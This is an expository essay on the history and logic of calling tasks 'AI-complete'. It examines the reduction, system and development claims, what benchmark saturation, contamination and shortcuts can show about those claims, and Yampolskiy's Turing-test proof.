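# AI-complete tasks and the evidence from benchmark progress and saturation

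## What "AI-complete" means and which tasks were given the label

Researchers in artificial intelligence call a task AI-complete if a machine would need general intelligence at or near the human level to do it as well as a person. General intelligence here means the ability to match people on most or all cognitive tasks. The usual examples are understanding language, seeing, and reasoning with common sense. The term dates from the 1980s, and for most of the time since, nobody could check whether these tasks required general intelligence, because no machine came near human level on any of them. Researchers have now turned most of the tasks into standard tests, and on many of those tests the best machines score as well as people or better.

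### The analogy with NP-completeness

The name imitates a term from the theory of computation. Computer scientists sort problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. The class NP holds the problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, whether or not it is quick to find. School timetabling is a familiar case: anyone can check a finished timetable for clashes in a few minutes, but finding one without clashes may mean trying an astronomical number of arrangements. ("Quick" has an exact meaning: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, which the field calls polynomial time.)

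A problem in NP is NP-complete if any instance of any other NP problem can be quickly rewritten as an instance of it, using a procedure called a reduction. If timetabling is NP-complete, then a fast timetabling program can be used to solve any NP problem quickly, by rewriting the problem as a timetabling problem, solving that, and translating the answer back. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete. Nobody has found a quick method for any of them or proved that none exists.

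Calling a problem AI-complete implies, by analogy with NP-completeness, that solving it would solve all the other AI-complete problems too. Erik Mueller made almost exactly this claim in his 1987 doctoral thesis on a computer model of daydreaming, where he described daydreaming as another AI-complete problem.

NP has a precise definition, and every proof of NP-completeness includes a reduction, which is a procedure for turning one problem into another. AI-completeness started with neither an agreed definition of an "AI problem" nor a procedure for turning, say, face recognition into sentence understanding. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, acknowledged the lack of proofs in a post to a mathematicians' mailing list. McCarthy (2007), in *AI-completeness*, called the notion worthwhile although no one had proved anything to be AI-complete. He proposed one candidate, the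 task of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic (the standard formal language of mathematics) is valid. A machine that could do this, and could also produce an example whenever a sentence asserts that something exists, could solve any problem that the logic can express. This is a reduction argument, but McCarthy pointed out that validity in first-order logic is undecidable, so no machine can do the task in full.

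### Where the term came from

Writers usually credit the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining the term, and usually cite Mallery (1988), a conference paper on what computers might contribute to foreign policy. The evidence for this attribution is rather thin. In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, a 2012 paper on the theory of the subject, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the attribution from Wikipedia and dated the coinage only to "the 1980s". Mueller's thesis at least shows that the term was in use before Mallery's paper.

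Yampolskiy also reprints the entry from the 1991 edition of the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. The entry associates the term with MIT and Stanford and defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution presupposes a solution to the "strong AI problem", the synthesis of a human-level intelligence. Its examples are building a system that sees as well as a human and one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. Both problems may look modular, according to the entry, but every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence the problems seemed to need. A later version of the entry has nearly the same text, with 2003 in place of 1991.

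The entry also describes an AI-complete problem as "in other words, just too hard," which is a different definition. If problems presuppose human-level intelligence, they are related by that shared requirement. If they are just too hard, they may have nothing else in common, since two problems could both be unsolved in 1991 for unrelated reasons. The looser sense seems to have become more common in practice. LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and rationality, defines the term by equivalence to creating artificial general intelligence, then notes that people mostly use it to convey difficulty.

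That would explain why the label was applied so widely. Yampolskiy's list of candidates, many of them from other people's papers, includes dreaming, commonsense planning, foreign policy, speech understanding, machine translation, working out the intended sense of an ambiguous word, and change management for biomedical ontologies. The mailing-list discussion in which McCarthy took part added more. Joe Shipman had proposed translating poetry and reading CAPTCHAs, the distorted text meant to keep automated visitors off websites, and Tim, in *AI-completeness*, found both halfway plausible. Shipman also suspected that writing bestselling novels was AI-complete because it is very hard even for humans. That reasoning is mistaken, since nearly everyone who cannot write a bestseller still has general intelligence. In reply, Harris (2007), in *AI-completeness*, thought it would be "cheating" to accept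 a very large neural network as a solution to an AI-complete problem. Tim saw no reason to rule out neural networks, but said that they could not play decent go or translate Shakespeare into good Chinese.

### Shapiro's six areas

The fullest early attempt to say which tasks deserve the label, and why, comes from Stuart Shapiro, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, in an encyclopedia article of the late 1990s that revises one he wrote at the start of the decade. Shapiro, in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls an area of research AI-complete when solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. He discusses six such areas, with a reason for each:

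- Natural language. The goal is a program that uses a human language as competently as a native speaker. Such a program would need encyclopedic knowledge, so it would be a complete intelligent system.
- Problem solving and search. Whatever AI researchers study, one can describe it as a set of problems to solve, so all of AI involves problem solving.
- Knowledge representation and reasoning. This is the study of how to store knowledge in a formal language and derive new knowledge from it. Shapiro takes the two together to be necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.
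- Learning. Why build an intelligent system, he asks, when one could build a learning system and send it to school? The ultimate learning machine would acquire general intelligence.
- Vision. If "interpreting" an image is taken broadly enough, the interpretation may need general intelligence, and getting it right implies general intelligence.
- Robotics. An intelligent robot has to cope with new circumstances. For that it must solve problems and learn, and those areas are already on the list.

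The reasons given for the label vary greatly in quality. The argument for problem solving defines the area so broadly that it picks out no particular task that a machine could be observed to do. Knowledge representation gets the label by assertion, without an argument. Robotics gets it because it depends on learning and problem solving, but this reason holds only if a robot needs those abilities without limit. A robot that learns the layout of one warehouse also copes with new circumstances, and it needs only limited abilities to do so.

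The vision entry is the most explicit about scope, because it depends on the word "broadly". Naming the animals in a photograph is a narrow kind of interpretation, while explaining why the people in it are laughing is a broad kind that may require most of what a person knows. Nearly every task on the list has a broad version that plausibly needs general intelligence and a narrow version that is easy to test, and anyone building a test has to choose between them.

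Shapiro saw part of this difficulty himself. Elsewhere in the article he points out that nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a *person* understands a language, and concludes that there can be none for programs either. He also describes how problems tend to stop counting as AI once programs can solve them. James Slagle's SAINT, the first program to solve calculus integrals at the level of a first-year student, counted as AI when it was new, but many people did not count the better programs that later came on the market as AI. If the label AI-complete is likewise removed from each task as soon as a machine does it, no result could ever count against the claim behind the label. A fair test of that claim uses the tasks that people named in advance.

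### The argument from language

Language is the case on which most later writers lean, and Shapiro's argument for it is short enough to lay out in full:

1. People have encoded, or could encode, virtually all human knowledge in human languages.
2. Understanding a natural language requires encyclopedic knowledge.
3. Therefore a complete natural language system will also be a complete intelligent system.

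If both premises are true, a complete language system would have encyclopedic knowledge. The conclusion requires a further premise, roughly that anything with encyclopedic knowledge and a command of language has the rest of intelligence as well. Shapiro neither states this premise nor argues for it, and it isn't obvious. A printed encyclopedia contains encyclopedic knowledge but can't do anything with it, so the system must at least be able to *use* what it knows, and Shapiro does not say how much use ordinary language demands. Following a news story about a military campaign takes some inference, but probably less than planning the campaign.

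There are two ways to supply the missing premise. One is to include the missing abilities in the definition of the task. Native speakers can follow a proof read aloud or plan a wedding over the telephone, so a system that matched them in every conversation would need the abilities those conversations require. This makes the claim nearly true by definition for whatever people can do in words, though it leaves out seeing and moving, and Shapiro lists vision and robotics as separate areas. It also means the claim can't be tested by sampling a small part of what speakers do. The other way is to treat the missing premise as a prediction about engineering, that nobody will achieve human-level language without building the rest of the mind, and this prediction could be wrong.

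### Bostrom's forecast

In the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reports that people now often think of fully human-level common sense and natural language understanding as AI-complete. He writes that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as a human adult would in all likelihood either have already built one that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or be "but a very short step from such a general capability."

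This makes the label a forecast of what to expect when an observable event occurs, or soon after. The forecast is hedged ("in all likelihood") and gives no length for the "very short step", which might be a month or ten years.

A few pages earlier, Bostrom describes a similar forecast that failed. Some experts in the late 1950s thought that building a successful chess machine would mean reaching the core of human intellectual endeavour. People once supposed, "perhaps not unreasonably" in his view, that grandmaster chess would require a high degree of general intelligence, including abstract concepts, flexible plans, and maybe a model of the opponent's thinking. A special-purpose algorithm running on fast processors turned out to be enough, and the resulting system could only play chess.

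Bostrom notes that language and common sense had turned out to be difficult, but he doesn't really argue that language is different from chess. Immediately after the AI-complete passage, he speculates that general reasoning, or some key ability involved in programming, might also be achievable with a surprisingly simple algorithm. The best reason to treat language differently is probably the one in Shapiro's premises, that a sentence can be about anything, while a chess position involves nothing outside the board.

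### Three claims under one name

Bostrom's "either already or very soon" joins two claims together, and the analogy with NP-completeness suggests one more. The three need different evidence.

The *reduction claim*, the literal analogue of NP-completeness, is that every problem people can solve can be rewritten as an instance of the task with little computation. Yampolskiy formally defined this version, along with a class of AI-hard problems that are at least as hard as any AI-complete one (in loose use, the two terms mean the same thing). If the reduction claim were true of machine translation, a perfect translator could, with a little conversion software, choose chess moves or diagnose a broken engine. It is hard to see how, because a translator given the question "What is White's best move?" returns the same question in French. Question answering is a better candidate, because people can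 phrase most of their problems as questions. Test scores cannot settle whether the claim is true of a task, but a working reduction would, as would a problem that people can solve and that no instance of the task can express.

The *system claim* is that any system that does the task at human level has general intelligence. The Jargon File's word "presupposes" suggests this claim, and so does Shapiro's conclusion about language. If the claim held for reading comprehension, the first program to answer questions about a text as well as an educated adult could also learn a new board game from its rules and plan a week's travel on a budget, without being built for either. One program that reads at human level but can do little else would refute the claim for reading comprehension, just as chess programs refuted it for chess.

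The *development claim* is weaker. It holds that once machines can do the task at human level, general intelligence is only a short step of further work away. The mathematician Timothy Chow proposed a version of it on the mailing list. In *AI-completeness* (Chow 2007), he called a problem AI-complete if the methods that produce a solver for it would also produce a solver for any other problem that requires intelligence. He noted that this differs from a reduction, because only the methods have to carry over and the first solver may be useless for the second problem. Shapiro's remark about sending a learning machine to school is close to this in spirit. If the claim were true of translation, the people who brought machine translation to human level should have been able to apply the same techniques to law, mathematics and programming, and to reach human level there soon afterwards. Testing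 the claim requires historical evidence about what followed once machines could do the task, how long it took, and whether the methods were the same. It also requires a definition of "soon", which Bostrom's forecast leaves open.

If the system claim holds for a task, so does the development claim, because no further step is needed, but the reverse does not follow. A narrow program that reaches human level therefore refutes the system claim but not the development claim, which is why Bostrom's two-part forecast is harder to refute than it looks. If the reduction claim were true, the system claim would almost follow. It might still fail because the rewritten problems could be bizarre instances of the task, such as a forty-page question that encodes a theorem, and a system could match people on ordinary questions but fail on those.

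All three claims are that doing the task implies general intelligence. The converse, that a generally intelligent system can do the task, is trivial, because general intelligence means matching people on most or all cognitive tasks, and the task is one of them. A generally intelligent system can also play noughts and crosses, which nobody calls AI-complete. So when writers call a task "equivalent" to general intelligence, only the first implication is informative. For the same reason, a very capable general system's success at translation is weak evidence that translation requires a general system.

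### Terms for the evidence

The evidence on these claims comes mostly from benchmarks. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. "Human level" on a benchmark refers to a *human baseline*, the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. Hurried crowd workers and attentive specialists can produce very different baselines for the same test. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems score near its ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them.

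A system can get a high score on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. One possible cause is *contamination*, which means that the system's training data includes test items, their answers or close variants, so the system may have stored the answers. Another is a *shortcut*, a pattern in the test items that offers an easier way to find the right answers. For example, if the correct option in a multiple-choice reading test is usually the longest, a program can do well without reading the passage.

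A *narrow system*, such as a chess engine, is built or trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. A *general-purpose model* is one that people use for many tasks without rebuilding it for each. The main examples are large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text. A general-purpose model is not necessarily generally intelligent in the sense above, since it may fall well short of people on some tasks. When Bostrom wrote in 2014, essentially every system in use was narrow, so it was easy to imagine a machine that understood language and little else.

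## What benchmark scores can and cannot show about the claim

Suppose a program scores 95% on a reading test and educated adults score 94%. Someone who believes that reading is AI-complete could take this as a sign that machines are close to general intelligence, while a sceptic could take it as proof that reading never required general intelligence. The score alone isn't enough to tell who is right, because that depends on which of the three claims they are arguing about and on how the program got its answers.

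### What each claim predicts

A single system would refute the system claim if it matched people on the whole task but fell short of them on so many others that it clearly wasn't generally intelligent. A narrow system such as a translation program easily meets the second condition, since it can't take a chess position or a travel budget as input. It is harder to show that the program translates as well as a professional in every kind of text.

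A general-purpose language model would also refute the system claim for reading if it read as well as an educated adult but failed at many other ordinary tasks, such as learning a new board game or keeping a small shop's accounts. This takes more work to show, because someone has to test the model on a wide range of tasks to find the failures.

Evidence for the system claim is harder to get. The best evidence would be a long record of capable groups trying and failing to build narrow systems that reach human level on the task, while only broad systems succeed. But once a general-purpose model does the task well and cheaply, few people have a reason to build a narrow system for it, so a lack of narrow successes after that date is weak evidence for the claim.

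If machines master one task but still lack the other human abilities long afterward, that counts against the development claim. How strongly it counts depends on what "soon" meant. Ten years without general intelligence after the task was mastered would refute the claim if Bostrom's "very short step" meant three years, but would be only weak evidence against it if the step could take twenty. If machines mastered the task only last year, it is too early to test the claim.

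A short gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Imagine that machines reach human level on thirty tasks within the same five years. Each of the thirty was then followed quickly by the rest, including any that nobody would think to call AI-complete, and the last one was followed by the complete set with no gap at all. A short gap therefore supports the development claim for a particular task only if that task came early and its methods are what produced the later successes. (How closely scores on different benchmarks move together is relevant here as well.)

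The reduction claim covers every possible instance of the task, whereas a benchmark score is an average over a few hundred or a few thousand instances that somebody happened to collect. No score, high or low, shows whether a working reduction exists, so no finite test can refute the claim. The same is true of NP-complete problems, for which there are both proofs and decades of practical results to compare.

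### Finite tests and all possible instances

Satisfiability, or SAT, was the first problem proved NP-complete. The input is a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the task is to decide whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Nobody has found a method that does this quickly for every formula. Yet engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers to verify hardware and software and to make plans (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023, *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*).

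Nordström (2015), in *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, reports that SAT solvers can handle real-world formulas with millions of variables, often in time roughly proportional to the length of the formula, but that people can construct formulas with only a few hundred variables that are far beyond the best solvers.

One well-studied family of hard formulas encodes the false statement that *n* + 1 pigeons fit into *n* holes with no two pigeons sharing. Each pairing of a pigeon with a hole has its own variable, so the version with 20 holes has 420 variables. Some clauses require each pigeon to have a hole, and the others forbid two pigeons from having the same one. A person sees at once that this is impossible. The reasoning in most leading solvers corresponds to repeated use of a single rule of logic called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest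 resolution proof of the impossibility grows exponentially with *n*. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson uses the same example in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), where he describes solvers trying one arrangement of pigeons after another, with no access to the overall reason every arrangement must fail.

Modern solvers might well saturate a benchmark of a thousand formulas from chip design. Even if no answers had leaked, the score would not show that SAT had stopped being NP-complete, or that the solvers could now solve every NP problem quickly. Fichte and colleagues make the second point by saying that solvers "are not NP oracles", an oracle being an imaginary device that answers every instance immediately. The hard formulas are still hard, even though solvers have improved, mainly through better algorithms. In a contest between twenty-year-old solvers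 on new computers and new solvers on twenty-year-old computers, the better algorithms mattered more than the better hardware.

A translation benchmark made of news articles has the same limitation. If translation were AI-complete in the sense of the reduction claim, the important instances would be those that encode chess problems or engine faults, and news articles contain few of those. A perfect score on news would therefore leave the question open. The comparison with SAT is imperfect because SAT has a proof of NP-completeness that does not depend on how solvers perform. Nobody has a comparable proof for translation, so the scores leave the reduction claim neither refuted nor supported.

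A finite test gives solid information about the kind of item it samples. If a system answers 400 randomly drawn items without a mistake, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on items of that kind is below about 1 in 130, because a system with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of answering all 400 correctly. This inference applies only to the population the items came from, and the system could still fail on kinds of item so rare that 400 draws would almost certainly miss them.

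Human-level performance is also a lower standard than solving every instance. Aaronson sees no reason to believe that people can solve arbitrary instances of NP-complete problems efficiently. In all our experience, problems that complexity theorists call intractable are at least as hard for people as for computers. A machine that reads at human level may fail on a text that no human could follow. This lower standard narrows the gap between a test and the whole task, but people could still answer vastly more questions than any test contains.

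Aaronson makes another argument about finite tests, against people who think no computer could ever hold a human conversation. Any conversation that convinces one person that another is conscious has a finite length, and he generously allows it 10²⁰ bits. In principle, then, a program could pass just by looking up replies in a table that pairs every possible conversation so far with a suitable reply. The table would not fit in the observable universe, so for open-ended conversation this is only a thought experiment.

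Such a table is practical for a published benchmark, because four hundred questions and their answers make a small file, and a system that has stored them can get full marks. In a later discussion of knowledge, Aaronson suggests that when we ask whether someone knows Spanish or the rules of bridge, we could be asking whether they have a method for answering a large, possibly unlimited, set of questions. He suggests adding "in a reasonable amount of time". By that standard, a benchmark score is evidence of an ability only to the extent that the system would have done as well on other questions of the same sort.

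### Four explanations of a saturated benchmark

When the best systems score near the ceiling of a benchmark, there are four main explanations, each with a check that helps distinguish it from the others.

- A general system has the ability. To check, give the same system many other tasks that people can do, without retraining or rebuilding it for each. It should match people on most of them.
- A narrow system has the ability. This system keeps its score on new items from the task but does badly on the other tasks, or cannot attempt them.
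- The score comes from contamination or shortcuts. To check, write new items after the developers have finished collecting training data, and alter some items so that any suspected shortcut stops working. The system's score should fall and people's scores should hold up.
- The test has lost resolution. The best systems may differ a good deal in ability, but the items are too few, too easy or too badly marked to show it. Adding items, especially harder ones, and correcting the answer key should spread the systems out again.

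A benchmark score can test the system claim only if the system really has the ability. If a narrow system has it across the whole task, the claim is false. If a general system has it, the claim still stands but gains little support. If contamination or shortcuts explain the score, nobody has shown that any machine can do the task, and the status of all three claims is unchanged. Lost resolution can accompany any of these explanations. For example, if the answer key is wrong for 5% of the items, a perfect reader and several almost perfect systems will all score 95%.

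The order of the checks matters, because it makes little sense to ask whether a reading program is narrow or general before knowing that it can read. People as well as the program need to take any new test. If the new items are harder than the old ones, everybody's score will drop, and the program's drop is then weak evidence of how it got the old answers.

Contamination and shortcuts need different retests. New questions keep a program from relying on memorized answers, but they may leave a shortcut in place. If question writers tend to make the correct option the longest, they will probably do it again next year. To detect that shortcut, testers have to balance the lengths of the options, or remove the passage and see whether the program still picks the right answers, as experimenters have done with reading tests.

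How far should one retest change anyone's mind? Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose a reader thinks at first that real ability and contamination or shortcuts are equally likely explanations of the program's 95%. Someone then writes new questions, and the program scores about 95% again. Say that a program with the ability would hold its score with probability 0.9, since the new questions might happen to be harder, and that a program without it would do so with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule gives

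(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82,

so the reader should now be about 82% confident that the ability is real. If the score had dropped instead, the same assumptions would give about 11%.

The result depends heavily on the 0.2 probability that a program without the ability holds its score, and most arguments about whether a retest was good enough are about this number. If the new questions contain the old shortcut, the probability might be 0.8, and a successful retest would then raise the reader's confidence only from 50% to about 53%.

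### How common saturation is

The most systematic attempt to measure saturation so far is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), in which Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks for language models. They took most of the benchmarks from the official reports of major AI developers, and included a benchmark found that way only if it appeared in at least five reports. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable *and* close to the highest level that seems achievable. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated.

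This definition of saturation doesn't consider human performance. The stated reason is that human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and that models may still differ measurably after they surpass people. This is sensible for deciding when to retire a benchmark, but it means that the number of saturated benchmarks doesn't show how many tasks machines do at human level.

To measure saturation, they compare the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅. They first estimate how much the difference between the two scores would vary by chance:

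SE = √[ ( *s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅) ) / *n*ₑ ]

Here *n*ₑ is an "effective" number of test items, which they set to the square root of the actual number. They divide the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by this standard error, *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, and define the index as exp(−*R*²). The index is 1 if the two scores are equal, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. They call values from 0.7 "high" and from 0.9 "very high".

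Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-item test and the fifth-best scores 93%. The effective number of items is 20, so the standard error is about 0.075, *R* is about 0.27, and the index is about 0.93, which counts as very high saturation. If all 400 items are used instead, the same scores give a standard error of about 0.017, an *R* of about 1.19, and an index of about 0.24, which counts as low.

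Akhtar and colleagues defend using the square root of the sample size by pointing out that their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, so the few enormous ones would dominate if the raw numbers were used. This is a reason of convenience, since 400 independent items do provide 400 items' worth of information. When the team repeated the analysis with full sample sizes, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore reasonably good for comparing how saturated benchmarks are, but much less reliable for counting how many are saturated.

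With that caveat, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Using full sample sizes could lower these counts but not raise them, because a larger *n*ₑ always lowers the index unless the first and fifth scores are equal.

The saturation index also doesn't show whether machines can do a task. Suppose the top scores on the 400-item test are 30% and 28%. The index is then about 0.98, higher than for 95% and 93%, because chance variation is larger for scores nearer the middle of the scale. A test that every model fails can therefore have a higher index than one on which every model gets a nearly perfect score. Lower scores can come with a higher index on real benchmarks too. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models in the study scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. On LiveBench, which its makers update regularly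 to limit contamination, the top models scored about 79%, and the index was 0.99.

The index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation because it has no independent estimate of the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score instead, and the top models are always close to that score, even when it is low. They warn that a cluster of low scores does not mean that models have solved the task. Anyone using the index to judge an AI-complete task would also need the scores themselves and a human baseline.

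### What predicts saturation

The study also looked for properties that make a benchmark more likely to saturate. In a regression that considered many properties together, the benchmark's age and the size of its test set had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and those with larger test sets tended to be less saturated.

Taken alone, the trend with age is modest. About 43% of benchmarks released within the previous 24 months were saturated, against about 55% of those older than 60 months, and the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers repeatedly optimise their models against the same fixed targets, though they say their analysis can't identify the cause. A simpler possibility is that the older tests were easier to begin with, because people wrote them for weaker systems. If so, part of the trend reflects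 real progress.

Part of the effect of size on the index comes from the formula itself, which includes the number of items. With scores of 95% and 93%, going from 400 items to 10,000 lowers the index from about 0.93 to about 0.70, even though the models are the same. Longer tests are still useful in practice because they distinguish better between similar models. But the effect of size reflects the precision of the measurement and shows very little about what the models can do.

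The study found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, which has attracted attention because common advice is to keep test items secret so that a benchmark lasts longer. However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few to rule out a useful effect. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the best possible result for secrecy, a simple comparison of counts could not have reached the usual 5% threshold. With 29 of the 60 benchmarks saturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6.5% of the time.

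Even a large study with the same result would not show that contamination is harmless. Keeping a test private is supposed to stop systems from memorizing the answers, but a system that acquires the ability being tested will saturate the private test as well as the public one. Measuring how much contamination inflates a score requires comparing the same system's results on exposed and unexposed items of equal difficulty, but the study compared different benchmarks.

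The 28 benchmarks in the study with closed formats, such as multiple choice, were about as saturated as the 31 that require a free answer. This is some evidence against systems reaching the ceiling mainly by guessing well among listed options, but free-answer tests can have shortcuts too. The researchers also found documented problems, including contamination, wrong answers in the key and ambiguous items, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. The benchmarks with known problems were more often saturated, but they were also older on average (about 51 months against 31), so people had had more time to find their faults.

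### The AI effect

Some people object that none of this matters, because people take tasks off the list as soon as machines can do them. Researchers call this the AI effect, and Slagle's calculus program is a standard example. One of the oldest definitions of AI is the attempt to program computers to do what only people could do until recently. Shapiro calls this definition "perpetually self-defeating", since "AI is left with only its failures."

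The objection has force. Suppose experts label ten tasks AI-complete, and narrow programs later do four of them at human level. If the experts quietly remove those four from the list, the system claim has never failed for the six that remain. Anyone who looks only at those six will conclude that the experts were good at spotting AI-complete tasks, even though they were wrong about at least four of the ten.

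Changing one's mind about a task is fine, however. People who believed that chess required general intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 learned something from the match. But they should not say afterwards that nobody ever thought so, because that hides the failed prediction.

Sceptics of AI-completeness can change the standard for success too. They can pick a benchmark that tests whether programs can name the main object in a photograph, then declare when programs succeed that vision never needed general intelligence. This does not refute those who called vision AI-complete if they said beforehand that they meant something broader, as Shapiro did. If they say so only afterwards, it is hard to know whether they are clarifying the claim or rescuing it.

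Both sides can avoid this by fixing the criterion beforehand. For the system claim, they must state which version of the task they mean, which people supply the human baseline and under what conditions, and how badly a system must do on other tasks to count as narrow. For the development claim, they must also state a number of years. Hardly anyone who used the term AI-complete specified this much. If Shapiro is right, no complete criterion is available for understanding a language. The best substitute is usually a test that people proposed as a measure of the task before any machine could pass it.

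Such tests often have faults that people discover only when machines start to do well on them, so a ban on all later corrections would be too strict. A fair correction must address a defect that can be demonstrated without citing the machine's success. If a program picks the right answers to a reading test with the passage removed, the test is defective whether or not any system has passed it. It is then reasonable to repair the test and run it again, provided that people still do well on the repaired version. Claiming that the questions must have been easier than we thought does not meet this standard if the only evidence is that a machine answered them.

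## The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing argued that the machine would need to imitate people in almost any field of human endeavour, since the interrogator can raise anything people can discuss in writing. He proposed the test decades before any machine had a chance of passing it, so he could not have chosen it to suit the results. Yampolskiy starts with the Turing test in his attempt to prove that some problems are AI-complete in the sense of the reduction claim.

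### Yampolskiy's definitions and proof

A proof about AI problems needs a definition of an AI problem. Yampolskiy bases his on an imaginary device called a human oracle, a function that takes in a string of symbols and returns another string, with people doing the work in between. Software may convert the input into something people can take in, for example by playing a file as a video, but it may not help with the thinking. The oracle comes in two versions. HumanBest has every mental ability that any person has. HumanAverage gives the average of everyone's answers, or some other combined answer when averaging makes no sense. An AI problem is any problem that a human oracle can solve, and the other definitions copy the theory of NP:

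- A problem is *AI-complete* if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time procedure can convert every AI problem into it.
- A problem is *AI-hard* if some AI-complete problem reduces to it, whether or not people can solve it themselves. Yampolskiy puts programming in this class.
- A problem is *AI-easy* if a computer could solve it in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem. Ordinary arithmetic qualifies, because the computer can ignore the oracle.

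The proof that the Turing test is AI-complete is short:

1. Passing the test requires human-like performance. Human oracles have that by definition, so passing the test is an AI problem.
2. Every other AI problem has an input string that states the problem and an output string that solves it.
3. Use the input as a question in a Turing test and the output as the answer to expect.
4. This conversion takes very little computation, so every AI problem reduces to the Turing test.

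If the argument is sound, anyone with a machine that passes the Turing test can type in a chess position or a description of a broken engine and get a solution.

Further reductions show that other tasks are AI-complete too. Someone with a perfect question-answering program could pass the Turing test by turning each of the interrogator's remarks into a question and sending back the program's answer, so question answering is AI-complete. Speech understanding is also AI-complete, because text-to-speech software can convert written questions into spoken ones, which a program that understands speech could then answer.

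Chess fails because a chess position can encode very little. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, which comes to less than 240 bits even counting illegal positions. That is about thirty characters of text, too few for most questions. The solution must also answer the question, and a chess move rarely does.

Yampolskiy requires that questions in the question-answering task be able to refer back to earlier ones. Without this condition, he thought, machines could already do the task, and he gave the example of Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against human champions. But his own proof turns each AI problem into a single question, so a machine that could answer every stand-alone question people can answer could solve every AI problem. Watson plainly could not, because it answered quiz questions, which are a small and rather uniform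 part of the task.

The argument about speech also depends on what the task includes. The reduction requires a program that hears a question and answers it, but a program that only transcribes speech would return the question in writing. So even if the rest of the proof were right, it would not show that speech recognition, in the sense of turning sound into text, is AI-complete.

### Where the proof goes wrong

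The "answer to expect" in step 3 is a problem because a reply in Turing's game succeeds if it keeps the interrogator from identifying the machine, even if it is incorrect. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying that it never could write poetry, and then gets an addition wrong after a pause of about thirty seconds.

Suppose the AI problem is to prove a theorem that only six specialists in the world can prove. HumanBest can prove it. A machine in a Turing test can reply "no idea, sorry", as most people would, and still pass. A machine can therefore pass the test without solving every problem that HumanBest can solve, so the reduction fails.

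Switching to HumanAverage makes the conversion work again, because "No idea" is then roughly what the oracle would say too. However, AI problems now cover only what typical people can do, and giving up counts as a solution whenever typical people would give up. This is a reasonable notion of human level, but far weaker than a claim about every problem that people can solve.

Another way to repair the proof is to change the test so that the interrogator can ask any question that at least one person can answer, and accepts only correct answers. The proof is then valid, but no one could administer the test, and passing it would mean answering every question that anyone can answer, which is AI-complete by definition.

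The argument also concerns every question an interrogator *might* ask, while a real conversation contains only a few. Chutchev (2010), in *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, treats the interrogator and the human witness as computer programs and proves that, for any such pair, some machine passes with replies that do not depend on the questions. Two fixed programs always have the same conversation, so a machine that plays back a recording of the witness's lines is indistinguishable from the witness. Chutchev also proves that no general procedure can construct the recording from descriptions of the two programs, so knowing that such a machine exists does not help anyone build it. Real interrogators are less predictable than programs, which gives the test most of its protection against recordings.

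The philosopher Kristina Šekrst has argued that even if AI-complete problems exist, solving one need not yield general intelligence. One reason to agree is that a solver needs help. Somebody has to notice a broken engine, for example, describe it in the right form, and act on the reply. A reduction handles only the description, and noticing and acting are also part of what people mean by intelligence.

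### Defining what people do

Yampolskiy took the idea of putting a person inside a mathematical model of computation from Shahaf and Amir's *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (2007), which describes a human-assisted Turing machine. This is a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, that can consult a human. In the simplest version, the human answers certain kinds of question correctly in a single step. In refined versions, the human takes time, is right only with some probability, or does better when paid. Shahaf and Amir then classify problems by how the work is divided between the human and the machine.

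Suppose software digitises a handwritten archive by reading most of the words and passing the smudged ones to a clerk. If better software halves the number of words the clerk receives, the machine is doing a measurably larger share of the work. Tracking this share fits Shahaf and Amir's stated aim of making progress in AI measurable, and it avoids an all-or-nothing class of AI-complete problems. A drop in the clerk's share is not direct evidence of general intelligence, though, because narrow software could eventually reduce it to zero.

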